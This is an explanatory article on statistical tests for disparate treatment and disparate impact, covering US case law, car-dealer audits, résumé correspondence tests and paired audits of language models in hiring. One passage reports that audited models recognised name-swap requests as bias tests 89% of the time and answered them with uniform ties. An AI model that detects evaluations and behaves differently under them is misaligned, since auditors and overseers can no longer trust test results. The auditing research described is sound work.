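# Testing for disparate treatment and disparate impact in human and algorithmic decisions: the Ayres approach and its assumptions

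## Two kinds of discrimination claim and what a test of each must assume

Discrimination law in the United States recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment is unequal treatment because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. An employer that turns an applicant away for being Black is liable for disparate treatment. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a facially neutral practice on a protected group, whatever the intent. An employer may be liable for disparate impact if it requires all applicants to have a qualification that few Black applicants hold and that has little to do with the work.

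Both claims often rest on statistics, because the reason for a single refusal is seldom clear. Analysts compare how often members of each group are hired, given loans or searched by police, or they compare outcomes among the people chosen. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist at Yale, has argued that the two claims call for different comparisons. Each comparison also requires assumptions about what the decision maker knew and wanted, which the figures alone do not supply.

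### The founding cases

The impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined its Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. In 1955 it began requiring a high school education for new hires in every department except Labor. When it gave up open segregation, it began requiring a diploma to transfer out of Labor too. It added two aptitude tests for new employees on July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, took effect.

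These rules applied to everyone but affected Black and white people very unequally. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found in another case that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included both of Duke Power's tests. The lower courts saw no proof of a discriminatory purpose, and the company could point out that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training.

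The Court still ruled against the requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure the ability to do the job. The opinion made business necessity the test, so an employer has to show that a requirement with unequal effects has a manifest relationship to the work. Duke Power had adopted its requirements without meaningfully studying that relationship, and the evidence suggested there wasn't one. Employees without diplomas had continued to perform satisfactorily. Over some sixteen months in 1965 and 1966, non-graduates made up almost the same share of the white workers the company promoted as of its whole white workforce.

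The Court also said that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that an employer may keep a test that excludes more members of one group if the test is a reasonable measure of job performance. A gap in hiring rates is therefore only part of an impact claim. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American legal actions over algorithms and found that computer scientists often overlook this. Computer science papers tend to equate disparate impact with any disproportionate outcome, and disparate treatment with any use of a protected trait as an input.

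The usual order of proof for disparate treatment dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, laid off Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, in a general layoff in 1964. He protested that the company's hiring practices were racially motivated and joined a "stall-in" that blocked the roads to the plant with parked cars. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, he applied, and it rejected him because of the protests. Under the Court's test, the complainant must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. The complainant may then try to prove that this reason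 is a pretext, for instance by showing that the company hired or kept white workers who had done similar things.

Statistical tests of disparate treatment follow the pattern of that comparison. An investigator looks for white workers who resembled Green in whatever the company gives as its reason, and checks how the company treated them. Nobody had to show that people who block roads are worse at being mechanics. In a footnote, the Court said that Green's case did not present the question from *Griggs*, which was whether a qualification bears a demonstrable relationship to successful work.

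Three years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court confined the impact doctrine to the statutes that provide for it. Two Black applicants to the District of Columbia police force had challenged "Test 21", a verbal ability exam on which recruits needed 40 out of 80 points. Black candidates failed it at four times the rate of white candidates. The applicants' motion rested on the Constitution alone, since Title VII did not cover federal employees when the suit began. The Court of Appeals applied the *Griggs* standard anyway, and the Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that a law or official act does not violate the Constitution solely because it has a racially disproportionate effect; the challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose. The majority reasoned that a rule based on effect alone would call into question many tax, welfare and licensing statutes that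 weigh more heavily on the poor.

Under the majority's opinion, unequal effects still matter to constitutional claims, because a court may infer purpose from all the facts, including the fact that a law bears more heavily on one race. In some jury cases, Black citizens were excluded so thoroughly that the exclusion was very hard to explain on any ground other than race. The same disparity can therefore be an element of an impact claim and circumstantial evidence for a treatment claim. Impact claims exist only where a legislature has created them. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) lists employment under Title VII, housing under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and broader laws in states such as Illinois and California.

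### How an impact case proceeds

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties. The EEOC describes the first step as mainly statistical. The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group, and the employer may challenge the plaintiff's figures or offer its own. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, the two rates are considered substantially different if this ratio is below 80%. The EEOC's guidelines offer this as a rule of thumb that may not suit every case.

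If the plaintiff proves the disparity, the employer has to establish business necessity. Title VII as amended in 1991, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This burden is heavier than the employer's burden in a treatment case. McDonnell Douglas only had to state a reason that was not racial, whereas an employer defending a diploma rule has to show that the diploma matters for the job.

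Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, point out that this step resembles a disparate treatment claim. Some older decisions describe it in terms of pretext. If an employer passes over a practice that is both more profitable and less exclusionary, one may begin to suspect that it intended to exclude. These legal standards remain the same even when federal agencies change how actively they enforce them.

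### Dislike and prediction

Economists distinguish two reasons people treat others unequally based on race or sex. One is taste-based discrimination, Gary Becker's term for disfavouring a group out of dislike, even when this works against the decision maker's own goal. For example, a firm that rejects a highly qualified Black applicant and hires a less qualified white one gives up profit. Bornholz and Heckman explain that Becker took the forgone profit as evidence that the managers were indulging a taste for discrimination.

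Statistical discrimination means using group membership to predict something the decision maker cannot observe. It can occur without any dislike of the group, and it may serve the decision maker's goal. Jung and colleagues mention an example from criminal justice. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a forecast that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose. A judge who corrected the forecast for sex would predict better, but would also be treating defendants differently because of their sex.

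In practice it is hard to tell which of the two is at work. *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, by Ayres and Siegelman, reported more than 300 paired audits in which testers followed the same bargaining script at car dealerships. Dealers quoted significantly lower prices to white men than to Black or female testers. Some evidence suggested that dealers were guessing from a customer's race or sex how much the customer would pay, but the data did not strongly support any single theory. Ayres and Siegelman still called the conduct disparate treatment.

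The law generally classes both forms as disparate treatment, which seems to follow from the text of Title VII. The statute forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". An employer that rejects a woman on the theory that women leave sooner has acted because of her sex. This wording contains no exception for theories that are true on average, and it does not require hostility. The distinction still matters to an analyst, because an employer that acts on dislike loses good workers and one that acts on an accurate prediction does not. A test that looks for that loss will tend to detect discrimination based on dislike and miss discrimination based on accurate prediction.

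### Ayres's thesis and an objection to it

*Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Ayres 2014), filed with the Supreme Court in a housing case, argues that disparate treatment and disparate impact claims need different statistical controls. Ayres was responding to James Scanlan, who had maintained in another brief that the measurement issues are essentially the same for both. A disparate treatment claim is about whether race caused the decision, so the analyst should control for every non-racial factor that may have influenced the decision maker, including foolish ones. A disparate impact claim does not require that race influenced anyone, and the analyst should control only for factors with a plausible business justification. Controlling for an unjustified factor introduces what Ayres calls included-variable bias, which can hide the effect the plaintiff alleges.

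Bornholz and Heckman think this overstates the difference. On their reading of *McDonnell Douglas*, whatever makes two people "similarly situated" must have some relationship to legitimate business purposes, so largely the same controls belong in both tests. An analyst who omits the controls leaves race as the only explanation, and so measures a disparity without showing that anything is wrong with it. They were criticizing Ayres's earlier work, parts of which they read as a call to omit every non-racial variable from an impact test. Their objection has less force against the 2014 brief, which keeps the controls that have a business justification.

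The remaining dispute is over how often employers rely on criteria that do not serve their business. Bornholz and Heckman expect this to be rare, and say that an observer who thinks a criterion irrelevant is usually taking too narrow a view of the business. In at least one case, *Griggs*, the employer could not show that its criteria served the business. Ayres concedes that the inquiries into disparate treatment and disparate impact overlap, since the same statistical model can bear on both claims and an employer's failure to monitor and correct an impact can support an inference of intent.

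### Three questions to settle before any test

The type of claim determines who counts as comparable. In a disparate treatment case, comparable people are those who looked alike to the decision maker except for the protected trait. In a disparate impact case, they are people with equal legitimate qualifications, even if they looked quite different to an employer that cared about factors other than those qualifications.

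A neutral rule can still involve disparate treatment if it was adopted in order to discriminate. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages and loan insurance to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared Black and white borrowers within the same neighbourhood would find no difference in treatment, even though the choice of neighbourhoods was the means of discriminating. Intent depends on why the rule was adopted, and to prove that, a plaintiff typically needs documents or admissions as well as statistics.

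Much of the later argument depends on risk, which here means the probability of the outcome the decision maker cares about, given the information available at the time of the decision. The outcome can be good or bad, so an applicant's chance of doing a job well is a risk in this sense. A forecast used to judge a loan officer's decision should include the applicant's payment history if the officer had seen it, but not otherwise.

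The goal is often harder to determine than the information. In *Washington v. Davis*, the parties could measure Test 21 against success in the police training course or against performance as an officer. The Court of Appeals required proof based on job performance and found it insufficient. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted success in the training course as the measure, and the test passed by that standard.

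Outside employment, there may be no agreed standard for deciding which disparities are justified. Ayres criticised a system for allocating donated kidneys because it gave priority to patients whose antigens matched the donor's, which favoured white patients. He argued that the claims of Black patients on dialysis outweighed the marginal improvement in transplant outcomes from matching. Bornholz and Heckman replied that he had found no adequate counterpart to business necessity. A firm in a competitive market has profit as its standard, but a transplant system might aim at the survival of the graft or at the health of the whole population. A rule that serves one aim may not serve the other, so a statistical test cannot show which differences are justified until someone chooses the aim.

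The analyst usually sees less than the decision maker saw. If lenders consult payment histories that differ between racial groups, and the analyst's data do not contain them, a comparison of lending rates can suggest discrimination where there is none. Sometimes even the protected trait is missing from the data. Chien and colleagues count missing data on group membership among the main practical obstacles in cases about algorithms, along with companies' control over the information an investigator needs. Even when race is recorded, it may differ from the race the decision maker perceived, which is what matters for a treatment claim.

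Outcome data are also incomplete, because outcomes are visible only for the cases that the decision maker chose. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it rejected would have done so. Duke Power was an exception because it had hired white workers without diplomas before it introduced the diploma rule, which gave the U.S. Supreme Court evidence of how such workers performed.

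### An invented employer

A hypothetical employer receives applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people. Of these, 600 white and 300 Black applicants hold a diploma. The employer hires a random half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. Every applicant, with or without a diploma, has a 70% chance of doing the job well.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
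| Diploma holders | 600 | 300 |
| Hired | 300 | 150 |
| Each applicant's chance of doing the job well | 70% | 70% |

Suppose that the employer wants only people who will do the job well. It hires applicants with diplomas and chooses among them at random. An analyst later has a file with each applicant's race, diploma status and hiring result, but it records job performance only for the 450 people hired, not for the other 1,550. The 70% in the last row of the table is part of the example, but the analyst cannot look it up in the file. Unlike Duke Power, the invented employer has no workers without diplomas, so the analyst cannot tell from its records whether a diploma makes any difference to the work.

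## Paired tests that change only the protected trait

The most direct way to test for disparate treatment is to show one decision maker two cases that differ only in the protected trait. If car dealers quote Black men higher prices than white men who follow the same script, and do so more often than chance would explain, the analyst does not have to look for other explanations. Researchers call this an audit when they send live testers and a correspondence test when they send written applications from invented people.

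### How to run one

The work has five steps.

1. Write a script that settles what each tester will say or submit, including answers to the questions the decision maker is likely to ask.
2. Match the two members of each pair on everything else the decision maker might notice, such as age, schooling and clothes.
3. Use chance to decide which firms to approach, which tester goes to which firm, and who goes first.
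4. Choose the measure in advance. It may be a price, a score, or a yes or no, such as whether the employer calls the applicant back.
5. Compare the results within each pair, and work out how likely a difference of that size would be if the trait had no effect.

Comparing the testers within each pair removes differences between firms, because both testers dealt with the same one. When the answer is yes or no, only pairs with split results contribute to the gap. Suppose employers give both applicants the same answer in 60 of 100 pairs, call back only the white applicant in 30, and only the Black applicant in 10. The gap in callback rates is 20 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is standard for such data, treats each of the 40 split pairs as a coin toss. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 in only two or three of every thousand sets of 40 tosses.

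### The Chicago car dealers

Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area, where they bargained for 306 cars. One member of each pair was a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other. All the testers were between 28 and 32, had three or four years of education after high school, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They told the dealer early on that they could arrange their own financing, so the dealer had no reason to worry about default.

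The testers did not know that someone else would visit the same dealership, or that the study concerned discrimination. This was a useful precaution. Neumark (2011) recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that testers in some well-known employment audits were told during training that discrimination was pervasive, and may then have unconsciously acted in ways that produced the expected result.

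Under the script, a tester picked a car, waited for an offer, and asked for one if none came within five minutes. After another five minutes, the tester made a counteroffer equal to the dealer's estimated cost. At some dealerships, the tester then split the difference in each round. For example, if the tester had offered $10,000 and the dealer replied with $12,000, the tester next offered $11,000. At others, the tester raised each offer by 20% of the gap between the sticker price and the tester's own last offer, regardless of the dealer's replies. The test ended without a purchase when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to bargain further.

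The measure was the profit the dealer would have made at the price quoted.

| Testers | Tests | Average profit, first offer | Average profit, final offer | Final offer compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | +$92 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | +$411 |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | +$1,101 |

Comparing within pairs changed these gaps only slightly, to $129, $405 and $1,061. The gap for white women could be due to chance. The first offer is the cleaner measure because the tester had hardly spoken by then. Black men's first offers were already $935 worse than white men's. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer his partner got by bargaining.

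An earlier Chicago study by Ayres, published in 1991, also found large gaps, but the groups ranked differently. *Further Evidence of Discrimination in New Car Negotiations* (Ayres, 1995) reports that dealers in the earlier study asked white women for markups 40% higher than white men's, Black men for more than twice the white men's markup, and Black women for more than three times. The later study, in which Black men fared worst, used only five Black men and eight Black women as testers, so individual manner could have affected the averages. Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that individual testers mattered, but they could not check for differences in manner that coincided with race. Across the two studies, the evidence that dealers charged Black customers more is stronger than the evidence on how much more they charged each sex.

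### Dislike, or a guess about the buyer

To find the dealers' motive, Ayres and Siegelman looked for signs of dislike among owners, salespeople and other customers. If owners disliked Black customers, Black testers should have done better at Black-owned dealerships. They did not, though the sample included only nine such dealerships. If salespeople disliked Black customers, white salespeople should have quoted Black testers worse prices and ended the conversation sooner. The salesperson's race made no clear difference, and salespeople spent about 13% longer with the other testers than with white men. If dealers feared the prejudice of their other customers, Black testers should have received higher offers in white neighbourhoods. Their final offers there were an estimated $600 higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

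Other evidence suggested that dealers were guessing what a customer would pay. They opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers. In a consumer survey from around that time, 61% of Black respondents believed the sticker price was not negotiable, compared with 31% of white respondents. Dealers were also more than two and a half times as likely to ask the other testers as the white men how they had got to the dealership, which could indicate how easily they could shop elsewhere. Yet Black testers who travelled to the suburbs, and so showed that they could shop around, got no better prices there. In about 4% of the tests, a dealer made a hostile remark about race or sex.

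Ayres later gave dislike a larger role. *The elusive nature of discrimination*, Moran's review of his 2001 book, reports that he separated the wish to avoid people of another race from the wish to leave them worse off. He attributed the prices quoted to Black men partly to the wish to leave them worse off, and the prices quoted to women mainly to guesses about what they would pay. The long negotiations fit this explanation, since they would be odd behaviour for a seller avoiding contact but not for one trying to extract more money. It remains an interpretation, because the script did not vary anything that would separate the two motives.

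Sales records measure price gaps between real buyers, who also differ in income, education and search costs. *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2001) traced about 65% of the premium that minority buyers paid for new cars to these differences. The Chicago testers presented themselves as alike, so the gap between their prices has to come from how dealers responded to them.

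### What the tester controls and what the employer fills in

A paired test assumes less than other tests do about what the decision maker knows, because the tester supplies the information. But live testers cannot be matched completely. *Race effects on eBay* (2015), which Ayres wrote with Mahzarin Banaji and Christine Jolls, acknowledges that a study like the car audits cannot easily rule out differences in demeanour that correlate with race.

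Correspondence tests use written applications, which removes the effect of demeanour. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Neumark, who reanalysed their data, puts the callback rate at 9.65% for white names and about three percentage points lower for Black names.

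A résumé still leaves things out, and the employer may fill the gaps with beliefs about the group. When treatment rises steadily with perceived quality, as a wage offer might, the average gap that a correspondence test measures is

gap = γ + (m_B − m_W),

where γ is any penalty the employer applies to Black applicants as such, and m_B and m_W are the average unseen qualities that the employer expects of Black and white applicants. The test gives only the sum. A claimant usually needs no more than that, since the law generally treats dislike and statistical discrimination alike, but a researcher who wants to know the motive does.

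Neumark suggests that a detailed résumé leaves less room for guessing, but this assumes the employer reads it. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) paid people to judge whether candidates had scored above a bar on a maths and science test, and let them buy up to five more clues about each candidate for five cents each. In nearly a quarter of cases they bought none, although buying at least three was always the optimal choice. Those who bought none also relied more on comparisons between the groups. Even when employers do use the extra information, it may not narrow a gap. In *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) show in a theoretical model that more information can widen the pay gap between two equally skilled groups when firms start with mistaken beliefs about them.

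### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman (Ayres's co-author on the car study) identified a problem that arises when the employer's answer is yes or no. It remains even when employers dislike neither group and expect the same average quality from both.

Suppose an employer calls an applicant back if the résumé's score plus the employer's estimate of qualities the résumé does not show exceeds 10. Across employers, these estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero for both groups, but they vary more for white applicants (standard deviation 2) than for Black applicants (standard deviation 1). No employer applies a racial penalty.

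| Résumé score of both applicants | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 2% |
| 9 | 31% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 84% | 98% |

A researcher who sent only résumés scoring 8 would report severe discrimination against Black applicants, while one who sent only résumés scoring 12 would report discrimination against white applicants. A weak résumé succeeds only if the employer imagines large hidden strengths, and a strong one fails only if the employer imagines large hidden weaknesses. Such large strengths and weaknesses are more common in the group whose hidden traits vary more. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and miss it where it does.

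The dollar gaps in the car study are less exposed to this problem, because a dealer quotes a price rather than making a yes-or-no decision. Variation within a group can still matter in another way. Ayres and Siegelman point out that a dealer may profit from quoting higher prices to a group that is willing to pay less on average, if a larger share of its members will accept a very high markup.

### Neumark's correction

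Neumark showed that a tester can separate a penalty from a difference in spread by sending résumés of more than one quality. In his model, with x for the résumé's score and c for the employer's bar, the callback rates are

white: Φ((x − c) / σ_W)

Black: Φ((x + γ − c) / σ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_W and σ_B are the two spreads. A single value of x cannot show whether γ differs from zero or the spreads differ from each other.

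Converting the rates for scores of 8 and 9 back into standard deviations from the bar gives −1 and −0.5 for white applicants and −2 and −1 for Black applicants. One more résumé point therefore moves white applicants by 0.5 and Black applicants by 1. If employers value a résumé point equally for both groups, only a difference in spread can explain this, so the Black spread must be half the white spread. Halving the Black figures to adjust for this gives −1 and −0.5, the same as the white figures, so no penalty remains. If employers had also docked Black applicants one point, the halved figures would have been −1.5 and −1. Each is 0.5 below the corresponding white figure, and multiplying that gap by the white spread of 2 gives the one-point penalty.

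The correction assumes a normal distribution, a hiring rule with a fixed bar, and employers who value at least some résumé features equally for both groups. The last assumption is partly testable. If several features vary across the résumés, the ratio of a feature's effect for Black applicants to its effect for white applicants should be the same for each feature. In simulations, Neumark found that violating this assumption distorted the estimated size of a real penalty but did not create one where there was none.

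He could apply the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because their study used both stronger and weaker résumés. Stronger résumés raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants. In his model, this implies a wider spread for Black applicants, which would have raised their callback rate because the résumés were probably modest relative to the standard for a callback. Removing this advantage increased the estimated penalty from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. These larger estimates are uncertain because the difference in spread was not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that the original gap was an artefact.

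Neumark knows of no legal authority that treats a gap caused only by spread as discrimination, and argues that such a gap depends on the quality of résumé the researcher happened to send. That dependence is a good reason not to generalise from the raw gap to real applicants. The lack of legal authority is a less persuasive reason not to call the gap discrimination, because an employer that acts on a belief about how the groups vary has still used race to decide. Heckman adds that audits sample the average firm, while applicants can look for work at firms that treat them better. This limits what an audit can establish about the whole labour market, but matters much less in a claim against one employer.

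### Changing the name in a file that software reads

With software, the tester can submit the same file twice and change only the name. The tester doesn't have to match the demeanour of two people, and can feasibly run tens of thousands of pairs.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran paired tests on 14 language models using about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to call a candidate. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes only for the white name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points among human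 employers. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onward significantly favoured white names. Four showed no clear gap, and the other nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. The evidence for a change over time depends on a single old model, but the absence of a pro-white gap in the newer ones is well supported for this task.

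*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less difference between groups. It sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the callback rate for Black names was 0.2 points below that for white names, with a margin of error that included zero. The only model in both audits was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in the test by Gao and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models and used only 12 base résumés, so their result does not contradict that finding, but it suggests that a gap of this size may not appear with other prompts and files.

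Other audits conflict more sharply. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Wilson and Caliskan of software that retrieves résumés by comparing numerical representations of text. The software favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists an audit of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. It also lists an audit in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result changed with the prompt. These studies used different models, tasks and names, so they do not give a single figure for "AI bias in hiring". An employer needs to test the model, prompt and type of answer it uses.

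The form of the test can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured in the rankings. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them as ties. They also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not evidence of fairness. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, only 2% of the models' answers mentioned such a test. The researchers also planted disparities of known size to check whether the audit could detect them. It reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. Anyone who plans to report a pass should run a similar check.

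If an applicant's name changes software's recommendation, it may also change the final decision, even when a person makes that decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment with 528 participants in which people who screened résumés with a simulated biased assistant followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### What else a name conveys

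Testers can't change an applicant's race directly, so they change the name and rely on the reader to infer race from it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from lists built with voter and mortgage records. It treats the race and sex labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about anyone's identity.

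A name may also suggest social class or foreign birth. If employers call Emily more often than Lakisha, some of the difference may come from assumptions about how much the applicants' parents earn. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names per group and choosing names with similar class associations. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used five name pairs for each combination of race and sex, concede that their design cannot separate race from class.

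A name swap can also miss discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers removed the identifying details. If the applicant's prose contains the same clue to race in both versions of a file, changing the name may do little to change what the model infers.

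### Why a pass leaves disparate impact open

The invented employer, which hires half of the diploma holders in each group at random, would pass a paired test. If a tester sent it 100 pairs of white and Black applicants with diplomas, it would hire about 50 applicants of each race. It would hire only the white applicant in about 25 pairs and only the Black applicant in about 25 others. It would hire nobody from 100 pairs without diplomas, so race would make no difference in either set.

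Among real applicants, the same employer hires 30% of white people and 15% of Black people. The impact ratio is 50%, far below the four-fifths mark. This gap exists only because real applicants differ in diploma status. The paired test cannot detect it, because the tester gave both members of each pair the same diploma status. The test also does not show whether diploma holders do the job better.

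Software that ignores names can have the same effect. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) built a tool that rescores each person after setting sex, race and age to the values of the favoured group, and flags the decisions that change. He tested it on American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to legal parity. The features he classed as merit, including education and weekly hours, were still correlated with the protected traits.

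## Comparing decision rates after controlling for what the decision maker knew

An analyst looking for disparate treatment in decisions that police, lenders or employers have already made has to work from records, because testers can only be used for new decisions. The people in those records differ in many ways besides race. A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a given decision, after adjusting for the other characteristics the decision maker considered. If a gap remains between people who looked alike in every other respect, race is the likely explanation.

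### Choosing the comparison population

Every decision rate needs a denominator. In a hiring case, it is usually the number of applicants, which is available from the employer's files. For traffic stops, it should be the number of drivers whom police saw committing an offence, but nobody keeps a list of those drivers.

In Oakland, California, 56% of the drivers police stopped were Black, compared with 35% of residents. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, explain why such a comparison is weak evidence of racial profiling and why the usual substitutes are also inadequate.

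| Comparison population | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Residents | Drivers from elsewhere; differences in car ownership, travel, driving behaviour and exposure to police |
| Licensed drivers | The same, except that it allows for who holds a licence |
| Drivers in crashes they did not cause | Differences in driving behaviour |
| Drivers counted by roadside observers | Offences the observers do not record |
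| People already stopped | Any bias in the stop itself |

Even the result of a roadside count depends on which offence the observers record. One survey of the New Jersey Turnpike found that nearly all drivers, regardless of race, exceeded the speed limit by at least 5 mph. Another survey of the same stretch found that Black drivers were more likely than others to exceed 80 mph. The right comparison depends on how fast drivers have to go before police stop them.

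Many analysts avoid the problem by studying decisions made after the stop, such as whether to search, because police records list everyone who could have been searched. Applicant files similarly list everyone who could have been hired. Both leave out people who were never stopped or never applied, including those discouraged by an employer's reputation.

### The regression and its race coefficient

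Once the population is settled, the analyst regresses the decision on the protected trait and on every other factor the decision maker used. For hiring, the simplest version is

P(hired) = a + b·B + c₁X₁ + … + cₖXₖ,

where B is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and X₁ to Xₖ are the other factors. The coefficient b is the difference in the chance of being hired between Black and white applicants who are the same on all those factors. A value of −0.05 means that Black applicants' chances were five percentage points lower. As Ayres argued, the list should include foolish factors as well as sensible ones.

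The regression is a shortcut for a simpler calculation, which *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) sets out. The analyst sorts people into cells with identical characteristics, subtracts the white rate from the Black rate within each cell, and averages the differences, weighting each cell by its size. This only works if each cell contains people of both races, a condition called overlap. Where a cell has people of only one race, the regression estimates the missing rate by extrapolating from other cells.

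The invented employer's file has two cells, applicants with a diploma and applicants without one. The employer hired half of the diploma holders of each race and nobody without a diploma, so hiring rates don't differ by race in either cell. The race coefficient is zero, and the diploma coefficient is 0.5. If the analyst left the diploma out, the race coefficient would be −0.15, the raw gap between hiring rates of 30% and 15%.

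Zero is the correct estimate of disparate treatment, because a Black applicant would have had the same chance if the employer had believed the applicant to be white. Like the paired test, the regression cannot show whether the diploma rule is justified, and an analyst testing for disparate impact may have to drop the control for having a diploma.

### What the analyst has to see

The test assumes that the analyst has recorded every factor that influenced the decision, or that any missing factors are unrelated to the protected trait among people who match on the recorded ones. Gaebler and colleagues formalize this assumption as subset ignorability. Let Z be the race the decision maker perceived, X the recorded factors, and Y(b) and Y(w) the decisions a person would receive if perceived as Black or as white. Subset ignorability requires that, within the group under study, Y(b) and Y(w) are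 each independent of Z given X.

Suppose a different employer considers 100 white and 100 Black applicants, all with diplomas. It hires 80% of those who bring a reference from a former manager and 20% of those who do not, regardless of race. The analyst's data do not record who brought a reference.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| With a reference | 60 | 40 |
| Hired with a reference | 48 | 32 |
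| Hired without a reference | 8 | 12 |
| Total hired | 56 | 44 |

The analyst finds that Black applicants with the same diploma were 12 percentage points less likely to be hired, and reports disparate treatment where there was none. This error is omitted-variable bias. Its size in this example is the effect of the missing factor on the decision times the difference in how common the factor is: 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.12. The bias can also hide real discrimination if the missing factor favours the group that the employer treats worse.

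If either number in the product is zero, there is no bias. For example, references could matter a great deal without distorting the result if equal shares of both groups had them. According to *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* (Hersch and Bullock, 2014), courts do not always check whether either number is zero. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1986), the EEOC offered regressions showing that Sears was less likely to hire women as sales representatives, after controlling for age, education, the job applied for and three kinds of experience. The trial court accepted Sears's objection that the regressions left out qualities such as assertiveness, friendliness and physical appearance. It did not require Sears to show that these qualities differed between men and women, or to establish statistically that they mattered in hiring.

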